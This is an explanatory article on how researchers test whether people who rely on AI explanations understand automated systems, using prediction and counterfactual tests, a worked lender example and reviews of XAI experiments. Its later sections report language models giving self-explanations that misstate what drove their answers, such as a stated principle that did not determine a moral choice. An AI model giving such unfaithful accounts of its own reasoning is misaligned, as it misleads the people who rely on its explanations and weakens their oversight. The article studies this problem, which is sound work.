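# Testing whether people who rely on AI explanations understand an automated system

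## What it means to understand an automated system, and how it can be tested

Lenders, schools, hospitals and public offices leave many decisions to automated systems. An automated system is a model, program or set of rules that turns the facts of a case into a decision or some other output. Examples include a credit-scoring formula, a procedure that matches pupils to school places, and a benefits code that officials apply claim by claim. Few of the people affected read the formula or the code. Instead, people increasingly ask an AI to explain it, summarise it or answer questions about it. An AI used in this way is an AI mediator, and much of what people come to believe about the system depends on the mediator's answers.

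After someone reads an AI explanation of a system, researchers can check their understanding with a self-report or a performance test. A self-report is the person's own rating of their understanding, confidence, satisfaction or trust. Researchers score a performance test against an answer key, which records what the system does, or would do, in the cases the test covers. There are four main kinds of performance test, and a person can pass one and fail another. The person may have to predict the system's output, say how the output would change if the case were different, find the system's errors, or act on the system to reach a stated result.

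### Why it matters

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that steady improvement in AI could lead people to lose their influence, a danger they call gradual disempowerment. This could happen without the sudden loss of control that accounts of AI catastrophe usually describe, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people or turn on them together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without human participation. As machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions and even companionship, institutions lose that reason to attend to what people want. For instance, a state that lives on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The pressures also spread from one domain to another, since companies that gain from replacing workers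 can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice this and stop it, mainly because the pressures reinforce one another. People would also have to be able to tell what their institutions are doing, and AI mediators could either help with this or only make people feel informed. With an AI's help, a tenant who could never have worked through the housing rules might follow a decision, see where the office departed from its own rules and object on the right grounds. Or the tenant might get a fluent explanation and feel informed, but be no better than before at telling a sound decision from a bad one. The institution would then lose a check on its conduct without anyone noticing. A survey asking tenants whether they understood the rules could produce the same figures in both cases.

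*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios, including the one in the larger argument, and argues that both assume technical progress in AI will continue uninterrupted while human power declines. The narrower worry does not depend on that assumption, because someone who misunderstands the rule behind a decision is badly placed to challenge it.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

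A test of understanding needs some view of what understanding is, and the most useful one for this purpose comes from the philosophy of explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, hold that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on. Their example is a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

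Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U covers unknown sources of error. The formula falls far short of a law of nature, but it still explains the plant's height because it lets someone work out how much taller the plant would have grown with a given amount of extra water. Hitchcock and Woodward call this answering a what-if-things-had-been-different question. The imagined change has to be an intervention, meaning that it affects the height only through the water. Drenching the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it does not qualify.

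On this view, explanations also differ in depth. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, but it holds only near the surface of the Earth. It leaves the planet's mass and radius implicit, whereas Newton's laws treat them as variables and so also give the answer for Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this difference as perhaps the most fundamental way one explanation can be deeper than another.

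The philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who receives an explanation can correctly believe that one thing happened because of another without understanding why it happened. To understand, they must grasp the relationship well enough to explain it, explain similar cases and draw the right conclusion when given the reason. Somebody who repeats an AI mediator's sentence, "the lender refused her because of a missed payment", has a true belief, but how they reason about the next applicant shows whether they understand the refusal.

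Philosophers still debate whether understanding why something is so reduces to knowledge of facts, and Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, describes this as one of the most debated issues in the field. Hills and De Regt argue that understanding involves abilities, and Sullivan and Hu are among their critics. The dispute has limited bearing on testing, because abilities are evidence of understanding even if they merely follow from it. It does affect how to interpret a failure, since a person may grasp a relationship but lack the words or practical means to show it.

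Research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions intelligible to people, has taken up the same idea. An early proposal, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), rates an explanation by the degree to which its audience can answer what-if questions that matter in the context. It also requires the explanation to be reasonably accurate. This requirement matters for AI mediators because a fluent but false explanation can also leave a person with ready answers.

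Speith and colleagues later sorted the relevant abilities into six groups: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting it, intervening on the system, explaining it and designing it. Of the four performance tests, error-finding matches the assessing group, and the prediction and intervention tests match the groups with those names. The counterfactual test comes more directly from the philosophers' what-if questions.

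*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements for self-explaining systems, builds on Speith's account to define a person as understanding something if and only if they have "one or several" of the abilities. This is a low bar, since one ability is enough. Buschmeier (2023) sets a higher one in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separating comprehension (knowing that something is so) from enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something) and treating deep forms of both as a precondition for agency.

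The choice of definition can change how many people count as understanding a system, as an experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* illustrates. They follow Speith and colleagues in treating successful prediction as evidence of understanding, but hold that no single ability captures all of it. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI sorted curves into two classes, helped by highlighting meant to mark the part of each curve behind the decision. The highlighting was fully correct for 51 participants, and 23 of them went on to predict at least 16 of 20 test decisions correctly. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of the 23 named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. All 23 understood the system under the "one or several" definition, but only about half did if understanding includes being able to state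 the rule. Baer and colleagues caution that the shape of a curve is hard to put into words and that some of the other 11 may have known more than they could express.

### One lender, four tests

An invented lender makes the differences between the tests easy to see. It gives each applicant a score,

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments,

with income in units of 10,000 pounds, and approves anyone who scores 5 or more. With no missed payment an applicant needs 25,000 pounds (2 × 2.5 = 5). One missed payment takes away 3 points, and making them good takes another 15,000 pounds, so the bar rises to 40,000.

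A reader asks an AI mediator how the lender decides who gets a loan. The mediator answers that the decision is based on income, and the reader concludes that anyone who earns 25,000 or more gets the loan. This is exactly right for people with a clean record.

| Income (pounds) | Missed payments | Score | Lender's decision | Reader's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 4 | refuse | refuse |
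| 30,000 | 0 | 6 | approve | approve |
| 30,000 | 1 | 3 | refuse | approve |
| 40,000 | 1 | 5 | approve | approve |

In a prediction test, which research papers call forward simulation, the person predicts what the system will do with a new case. For example, the reader might predict the lender's decisions on 100 applicants, of whom 80 have no missed payment and 20 have one. The reader gets all 80 right. Of the 20, 10 earn at least 25,000 but less than 40,000, and the reader wrongly expects the lender to approve them. The other 10 earn either too little to be approved under any rule or enough to be approved despite the missed payment, and the reader gets these right. The total of 90 out of 100 overstates the reader's understanding, because among the 20 applicants with a missed payment the reader predicts only 10 decisions correctly, no better than guessing by coin flip. The total depends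 largely on the mix of applicants, and the reader would have scored 100 if all of them had clean records.

A counterfactual test asks how the output would change if a case were different. Suppose a lender approved an applicant with an income of 30,000 and a clean record, and the test asks whether it would still approve the applicant after one missed payment. The reader says yes, but the correct answer is no, because the missed payment lowers the score from 6 to 3. The reader's rule works only while the applicant's record is clean, and the reader has not noticed that the rule depends on this.

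The test result depends heavily on which change the examiner picks. The reader would have answered correctly if asked about a fall in income to 20,000. A rise to 35,000 would have tested very little, because the decision stays the same, and Hitchcock and Woodward count a change as a testing intervention only if the outcome changes with it. The answer key has to cover cases that never occurred, and in this example the formula gives those answers.

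In an error-finding test, the person must identify cases or conditions in which the system goes wrong. Suppose a fault in the lender's software drops a missed payment from one file, and the lender approves an applicant who earns 30,000 and should have scored 3. The reader misses this error because they expect approval at that income, and would probably report the ten correct refusals as mistakes. The examiner needs a standard of correctness that is independent of the system's output. The lender's own rule can be that standard when the complaint is that the software departed from it, but a complaint that the rule itself is unfair requires a standard from another source.

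In an intervention test, the person has to repair, change or make the best use of the system to reach a stated result. Suppose someone who earns 30,000 and has one missed payment is refused and asks the reader what to do. The reader cannot help, because the reader's rule predicted an approval. Anyone who knew the formula could say that an income of 40,000 would be enough, or that the applicant should check whether the missed payment was recorded by mistake and, if so, have the lender remove it. Unlike prediction, which goes from a case to its output, giving this advice means starting from the output the applicant wants and finding a change that would produce it, so the reader has to know which facts count.

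Not everyone needs to pass every test. A broker who just wants to know where to send clients may only need to predict the system's decisions, while an auditor needs to find its errors and a refused applicant needs information to act on. Results also depend on whether the AI mediator is available during the test. A reader who can ask it one more question might well pass all four tests. Retained understanding is what a person can still do on a performance test without the mediator, so examiners who want to measure it have to remove the mediator first.

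The reader's self-report would not reveal this problem, because the explanation was short and clear and fits most applicants. If the reader claims an average confidence of 95 per cent in the 100 predictions, the calibration gap (average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers) is only 5 points. For the 20 applicants with a missed payment, the same confidence leaves a gap of 45 points. Psychologists call a general form of this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

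Baer and colleagues found something similar in a study that did not use invented lenders. When the highlighting overlapped only 55 per cent with the part of the curve that mattered, participants predicted 52.5 per cent of decisions correctly on average, against 50 per cent for guessing. Even so, 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those whose highlighting was fully correct. Participants' ratings of their understanding were correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlighting, and the correlation was weak to moderate.

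An agreement measure records how often a person accepts or adopts the system's output, whether or not the output is right. A trusting reader who accepts all 100 of the lender's decisions reaches full agreement without knowing anything about the rule. A reader who checks each decision against the 25,000 threshold accepts 90 and objects to ten correct refusals. Both would also accept the approval that the software fault produced. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, but it raises the agreement score.

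## Predicting what the system will do

The prediction test is simple to describe and to score, but its results are easy to misread.

### How a prediction test works

The test usually begins with a learning phase. Participants see a series of cases, guess the system's output for each one and then see the real output. Some also see an explanation. In the test phase, they predict the outputs for new cases without feedback. A person's accuracy is the share of these predictions that match the system's output.

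A prediction can be correct even when the system is wrong. If a spam filter puts a genuine wedding invitation in the junk folder, the correct prediction is "junk", and a participant who answers "not junk" because the invitation looks genuine is marked wrong. People can easily answer with what they think is true instead. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers and told them to give the model's answer, not their own.

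Some explanations replace the system with a simpler model that people can follow, so a person's prediction can be scored against the output of either one. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a comparison of explanation techniques, counts a match with either as a success. The two outputs differ wherever the simpler model gets the system wrong, and a person making a real decision has to deal with the system's output.

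An accuracy figure also needs something to compare it with. If a system produces two outputs equally often, guessing gives 50 per cent. If a lender approves 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always answers "approve" scores 80 per cent, so that is the mark to beat. Researchers also need a group that sees the same cases without the explanation, because people learn something from the cases alone. The difference between the groups is the gain from the explanation:

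gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The gain can only be small if people already predict well without help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent is a gain of 10 points and a normalised gain of 0.25, because it removes a quarter of the errors. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent is a gain of 5 points but a normalised gain of 0.5. A negative value means the explanation misled people. The normalised gain becomes unstable when accuracy without the explanation is close to 100 per cent, because the divisor is then tiny.

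The normalised gain can also fall because a system has become easier to predict without explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to act consistently with their own explanations, reports that after one form of training, the accuracy of a predictor that never saw the explanation rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent. This left less room for the explanation to improve predictions. Similarly, if an office simplified its rules, the public might predict its decisions better, and each explanation would appear to help less. Studies should therefore report accuracy with and without explanations as well as the gain.

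### A task where prior knowledge is no help

Baer and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each curve consisted of 200 points that varied at random. Somewhere in each curve, the researchers added either a peak, which made it class A, or a valley, which made it class B. This feature took up 30 points and was hard to pick out because the random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of about the same size. The highlighting marked the feature's location but did not show the class. Participants had to work out for themselves that they should check whether the highlighted stretch was a peak or a valley.

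The AI was simulated, so the researchers set the class of every curve and knew the reason for each decision. This let them control how wrong the highlighting was. They set its sideways position so that it overlapped with the true feature by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and kept its appearance the same. Participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw only one of these levels. They predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then of 20 test curves without it. Each set had equal numbers of the two classes.

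| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Few people in the top group scored near its average of 69 per cent. Many scored close to 50 per cent, while 45 per cent of them got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone flipping a coin would manage about 6 times in 1,000. Nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 15 right, and their scores were hardly more spread out than guessing would produce (a standard deviation of about 11 points). The faulty highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points.

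Baer and colleagues counted a 10-point loss in accuracy, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, as large enough to matter. Compared with full overlap, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 per cent overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent. The difference between 70 and 55 per cent was not meaningful. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, because the confidence interval for the estimated 6.6-point loss ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The results suggest a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent overlap, below which an explanation of this kind is almost useless.

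Among people shown fully correct highlighting, about half of the 23 good predictors could not name the right rule. Naming the rule but predicting poorly was much less common, as 12 of the 14 people in that group who named it predicted at least 16 curves correctly. At 85 per cent overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named the rule predicted that well. Baer and colleagues note that their coding may have been generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as the right rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting and not the curve under it. Some good predictors who named a wrong rule may also have learned to use the highlighting without understanding what the AI did.

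People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurate they were. Participants rated five statements, including whether they understood how the AI worked and whether the explanations seemed complete. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but averaged over the four groups, none had a correlation above .24 with accuracy.

Baer and colleagues split the group with fully correct highlighting into good and poor predictors to see where the link between ratings and accuracy came from. The correlations were .21 to .33 among the good predictors, but there was almost no relation among the 28 poor predictors (−.15 to .10), so the ratings were least informative about the people who most needed help. The result is only suggestive, because both subgroups are small and splitting people by the outcome itself distorts correlations.

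### With the explanation in view, or taken away

Baer and colleagues withheld only the AI's answer during the test and left the highlighting on the screen. Their accuracy figures therefore show how well people could use an explanation while looking at it, but did not measure retained understanding. The highlighting marked the part of the curve that mattered, and participants had to tell a peak from a valley and match it to a class. Without the highlighting, even someone who knew the rule would have struggled to find the right peak among many similar ones. A benefit claimant is in a similar position if she can judge her own case only while an AI mediator is pointing to the clause that applies.

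The experiment also had no group without highlighting, so it can compare better and worse explanations but cannot show how much having an explanation helps. For the same reason, Baer and colleagues cannot tell why people did so badly at 70 and 55 per cent overlap. The highlighting may have contained too little usable information, or it may have drawn people's attention away from the right place.

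An older experiment compared people who had seen explanations with a group who had not, and removed the explanations for the test. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 people to predict how two models would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and the other was built on BERT, a neural network that processes language. The researchers chose this task because people are right only about 60 per cent of the time, while both models reach almost 90 per cent, so participants had few firm ideas of their own to confuse with the model's.

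Participants first guessed the model's verdict on a review. In training, they then saw the verdict and, in most groups, highlighting on the words that had influenced it. They could also edit the review and watch the model's verdict and confidence change as they typed. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw the model's verdict on about 225 different texts. A test review without highlighting followed every two training reviews. The researchers alternated training and testing because participants in an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal (2020) had trouble remembering what they learned in training.

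This access did little to help people predict the models' verdicts. People who saw the simple model's word weights predicted 54.5 per cent of its verdicts correctly, and those who saw no explanation predicted 53.1 per cent. For the BERT model, the four groups with explanations scored between 55.7 and 60.5 per cent, and the group without scored 57.1. None of these differences was statistically significant. Arora and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence against the explanations than earlier negative results, because participants could test their own ideas on the model and still struggled to predict even the simple one.

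Someone can score poorly on a prediction test and still have learned something about the model. The same participants also had to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its verdict, without changing what the review said about the stay. One group had seen lists of the words most typical of each verdict. Tested without the lists, this group reversed the BERT model's verdict on 31.6 per cent of reviews, against 12.4 per cent for people who had never seen an explanation, but it predicted only 55.7 per cent of the verdicts correctly. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can pick up a few connections between words and verdicts without knowing how all the words combine. Editing needs only one or two words that work, but prediction requires weighing the whole review at once.

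The word lists came from a simpler model trained to copy the BERT model, and the copy agreed with the original on 88.2 per cent of a large set of reviews. Someone who could predict the copy perfectly would still have mispredicted the original on about one review in eight.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 online participants to predict an AI's decisions on wine quality, forest type or income from five facts about each case. One group never saw an explanation. Another saw a bar for each fact showing how important it was, and a third saw bars that also showed which decision each fact favoured. After ten training cases, each person in the two groups with bars predicted 18 cases with them and 18 without, then repeated the whole sequence.

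People who had trained with bars generally predicted better than the group without explanations, even when they no longer saw the bars, although the statistical results varied between the three datasets. This is some evidence of retained understanding, but the systems had far fewer inputs than a hotel review has words. The researchers had also excluded 165 other volunteers, a third of the total, who failed questions on how to read the display. The result therefore applies only to people who could read it, while a public office would also have to serve those who could not.

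Bin Rawshan and colleagues also fitted models of different reasoning strategies to people's answers. When the directional bars were visible, all the participants whose answers matched a strategy added up the bars and chose the side with the larger total. Without the bars, only 32 to 65 per cent of them, depending on the dataset, still did this from memory. The others went back to relying on a few facts they thought mattered, like people who had never seen an explanation.

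### Passing without understanding

An explanation can also reveal the answer, as it does when participants add up bars. One participant in an earlier part of the same study chose a label because there was "more blue" on the screen. This method works with any such display and requires no knowledge of wine or of how the AI judges it. An AI mediator can reveal the answer more directly. A sentence such as "she was refused because of a missed payment" already contains the decision, so asking what the lender decided tests only whether the participant can read it. Researchers can avoid this by removing the explanation before the test or by checking that it does not reveal the output.

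Easy cases can also let people pass without understanding the system. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a question, a language model's answer to it and a follow-up question, and asked how the model would answer the follow-up. Some follow-ups only changed a word such as "all" to "some". Participants correctly predicted 82 per cent of these answers before seeing any explanation, many by assuming the model would repeat its first answer. Unbalanced cases have a similar effect. The reader of the invented lender's rule got 90 of 100 decisions right while ignoring missed payments. Examiners can guard against this by including enough cases where the likely wrong rules and the real one give different outputs.

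The effect of general knowledge is harder to remove. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who knows the subject well but has never heard of the system will predict about 90 per cent of its outputs just by giving the true answers. One remedy is to choose test cases so that the system is right on only half of them. Someone who always gives the true answer then scores 50 per cent. But these cases no longer resemble the ones people normally meet, so the scores cannot show how often people would predict the system correctly in ordinary life.

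Balancing the cases in this way does not fully solve the problem. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, with language models as the predictors. Given only the names of the possible outputs, the models were still more than 70 per cent accurate on several datasets. To be that accurate, a predictor must match at least 40 per cent of the system's errors. The models presumably made some of the same mistakes as the system, and people may do so too when a case is misleading. An invented task such as the one with the curves avoids this problem, but it cannot show how people's existing beliefs about lenders or schools affect what they learn.

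A wrong rule that fits the common cases is the hardest to detect, because the person may be using it in good faith and predicting well. Some participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study looked only at the pattern of the importance bars. One thought that a wine was of the first type whenever its "vinegar taint" had a higher importance than its alcohol. This rule ignores how much of either the wine contains, although the amounts affect their importance. Asking people to state their rule, as Baer and colleagues did, helps to find wrong rules, but testing people on new cases where the stated rule and the real one predict different results would give better evidence.

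### When a machine stands in for the person

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly replace the human participants with a language model. The model reads examples and explanations of a system's outputs, then predicts the system's outputs on new cases. If it predicts better with the explanations than without them, the researchers count them as useful. Mayne and colleagues used five such predictors to test how well 18 language models explain their own answers. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent.

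These figures measure whether the explanations contain the information a capable reader needs to work out the system's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues use them to judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true to how the model decides. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from whether people find an explanation understandable and whether it helps them reach their goals. A faithful explanation can still fail on both counts. A machine predictor also reads every word, whereas people may skim an explanation or forget it before the test.

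Machine predictors may not be using the explanation much either. Poché and colleagues studied a system that assigned short biographies to professions. One explanation method linked the dentist class to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that class. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the predictors scored 71.2 per cent with either method. Poché and colleagues suggest that the predictors mostly solved the task themselves and made little use of the information they were given about the system, although the results do not prove this.

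Hiding the names of the professions behind labels such as "Class 0" created a different problem. An explanation that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon" beat every real explanation method because it revealed what the labels stood for, even though it contained nothing about how the system worked. Poché and colleagues recommend deliberately including an explanation of this kind in every such test. They used fairly small language models, of up to 15 billion parameters, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

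Hong and Roth tested explanations on both machine judges and people. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker machine judge by about 30 points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15, while human participants gained 2 points, from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the machine averages cover explanations by three language models and people saw only those by GPT-4. On the questions that people answered, the machine judge gave the same prediction as the human only about 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing would produce agreement half the time. The difference between the two machine judges also shows that the gain depends on the reader, so a machine's score applies only to that machine reading that explanation.

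No simple correction would turn machine scores into human ones. Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained three standard machine-learning models on the same cases that their participants had seen. On the income data, two of the models predicted the AI better than people did when there was no explanation. With the directional bars, all three did worse than people, who had worked out that they could add up the bars. The researchers had more success with a model of human reasoning that includes memory limits and the strategies people had described. Its average accuracy across conditions correlated closely with that of people (.988). However, they had fitted the model to the answers of their 335 participants. They recommend using it to form hypotheses that studies with people must then test.

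Research on simulated participants outside explainable AI supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models do not react as people do when small changes in wording alter the meaning of a question. This matters for tests of understanding because a small change in wording may determine whether people follow an explanation or misread it.

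*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with matched human participants whose views could change in a discussion. None of the models reproduced the participants' starting views. The models' changes of opinion differed significantly from the participants' and came close only when the researchers supplied the real starting views. A model standing in for a tenant would probably have the same difficulty, because what a tenant learns from an explanation depends partly on what she already believes about the housing rules. Researchers would have to ask her about those beliefs.

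## Saying what would have happened in a different case

A person who has the wrong rule in mind can still pass a prediction test on cases where that rule gives the same output as the real one. In a counterfactual test, the person starts from a case whose output they already know and says what the output would have been if something about the case were different. To answer correctly, they have to know whether that difference affects the system's output.

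In the invented lender example, the reader believes that an income of 25,000 pounds always secures a loan, and correctly predicted the decisions on all 80 applicants with clean records. Suppose that 40 of these applicants earn at least 25,000 pounds but less than 40,000. If an examiner asks what the lender would have decided had each of the 80 missed one payment, the reader answers that nothing would change. But the lender would have refused the 40 applicants in that income band, so the reader scores 40 out of 80.

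The test is harder only because the change affects something the reader's rule leaves out, so the question writer needs some idea of what people are likely to miss.

In a counterfactual test, the examiner can either change the case and ask the person to predict the new output, or ask the person to find a change that would alter the output. Guessing works half the time on a yes-or-no prediction, but it rarely works when the person has to choose which fact to change, in which direction and by how much.

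Asking people to name a change that would reverse a decision has its own weakness, because they can choose a factor they already know about. Suppose a lender approved an applicant who earns 30,000 and has a clean record, and people are asked what would have led to a refusal. "An income of 20,000" is a correct answer, even from someone who doesn't know that missed payments count. The answer shows that the person knows one factor that matters. Asking what the lender would decide in a well-chosen set of changed cases can show whether they have overlooked others.

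For either form, the examiner can easily produce the answer key for a formula or a school-matching procedure by running it again with different inputs. This is harder when the decision depends on an official's discretion.

### The first paired experiment

In 2017, the machine-learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described both prediction and counterfactual tests. In their counterfactual test, people would edit a case to change the system's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests and, as far as they knew, were the first to measure counterfactual understanding of a machine-learning model. They instead asked people to predict the output for cases that the researchers had already edited, because this was easier to do on a large scale.

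The study included 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers. One system judged whether a line from a film review was positive or negative, and the other judged whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 cases, each with its correct label, the system's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the system's output for the altered version, then made the same predictions again with an explanation of the original output in view. The gain was the second score minus the first.

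The prediction test also had rounds before and after the explanations. Participants studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so giving the true answer did not help participants. The output changed for about half of the altered cases, so repeating the original output did not help either. Before seeing any explanations, participants averaged 69.7 per cent on the prediction test and 63.1 per cent on the counterfactual test.

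| Explanation | Gain on prediction test (points) | Gain on counterfactual test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for individual words or facts (LIME) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| A condition that makes the output very likely (Anchor) | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| A similar known case (Prototype) | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Step-by-step edits until the output changes (Decision Boundary) | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined (Composite) | −2.1 | +7.4 |

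Only the 9.5-point gain was statistically significant. The evidence for it is modest because one significant result in ten comparisons can easily arise by chance, and the margins of error were around 8 to 12 points. Every explanation raised the average counterfactual score, perhaps because participants could read it beside the question instead of remembering it. However, no group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from answering a second time.

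An explanation can be accurate without helping people predict what a system would do in a different case. The system rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated an altered version, which began "A teary film" and had two other words changed, as negative. Anchor had explained the positive rating with the single word "bittersweet". This meant that similar reviews containing the word would almost always be rated positive, but it did not show what would happen without the word. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change correctly. Similarly, telling a refused loan applicant that a missed payment was enough for a refusal does not tell her whether she would have got the loan if she had made the payment on time.

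Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" These ratings did not predict whether they then got the altered case right. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. Hase and Bansal note that this does not rule out a relationship. Any relationship was still too weak for ratings to replace the test.

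### When a language model explains its own answers

The explanations in that experiment came from separate methods applied to a classifier. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers in ordinary sentences, as an AI mediator does. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

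Chen and colleagues asked language models to write altered questions related to each explanation. Three people then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and if so which one. The researchers used two measures:

precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer ÷ questions where the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions where the explanation implies an answer

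If an explanation implies answers to ten altered questions and the model gives eight of those answers, its precision is 0.8. Generality measures how varied these questions are. For example, "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of their six main words (hard, find, Casablanca). Their similarity is 0.5 on one of the scales Chen and colleagues used, so an explanation that implied answers to only these two questions would have a generality of 0.5.

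The two measures, precision and breadth, have to be read together. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can be very precise yet teach people little. The statement that the invented lender decides on income covers a wide range of applicants but is wrong about some of them. In the experiment the two measures were almost unrelated, so a broad explanation was about as likely to be precise as a narrow one.

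On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision averaged about 80 per cent. It was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after answering. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the measure responds to bad explanations. But the measure includes no comparison with people who saw no explanation, and it leaves out the roughly two in five altered questions that the explanation did not settle.

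People's opinions were again a poor guide to an explanation's precision, which correlated at only about .01 to .02 with how factually correct and coherent they found it. Different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at about .38, so noisy ratings cannot explain the near-zero correlation with precision. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to give explanations people approve of may not make its behaviour easier to anticipate.

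Mayne and colleagues later looked for the worst cases among their 18 models. They called an explanation highly misleading if all five machine predictors wrongly predicted the model's answer to the altered case after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Either answer looks principled on its own, and only comparing them shows that the stated principle did not determine the model's choice.

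### People and machine judges

In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped machine judges far more than they helped the 28 students. The students' accuracy rose by only 2 points, but their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The sample is too small to measure a small gain in accuracy reliably, but explanations that raise confidence much more than accuracy can easily leave people overconfident.

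Each student predicted the model's answers to altered versions of a question and gave reasons. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no. In an altered version, the Oscars were modified to match standard pins in size, shape and weight.

The students' reasons show that explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that students could apply directly to the altered question. Students often got stuck when the altered question changed a condition the explanation did not mention. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One student read that the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would judge police work dangerous.

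Much of the larger gain for the two machine judges, one weaker and one stronger, comes from the scoring. Students had to choose yes or no even when they had no idea, but a machine judge could decline to predict, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, an explanation raised the weaker judge's score from 35.8 to 65.9 per cent. The share of questions for which it made a prediction rose from 44.2 to 77.2 per cent, while its accuracy when it did predict rose only from 80.8 to 85.4 per cent.

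Most of the gain therefore came from the judge answering more often. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its scores would have been about 64 and 77 per cent, a gain of about 14 points instead of 30. This is still well above the students' 2 points, but the gap is much smaller than in the published figures.

Explanations could also reduce agreement between people and machine judges. On questions that added background facts, the stronger judge and the students made the same prediction 66 per cent of the time before seeing explanations and 48 per cent afterwards. On questions that reversed an assumption, like the one about the modified Oscars, agreement rose from 34 to 60 per cent. A machine judge that matches people on one kind of question may therefore not match them on another.

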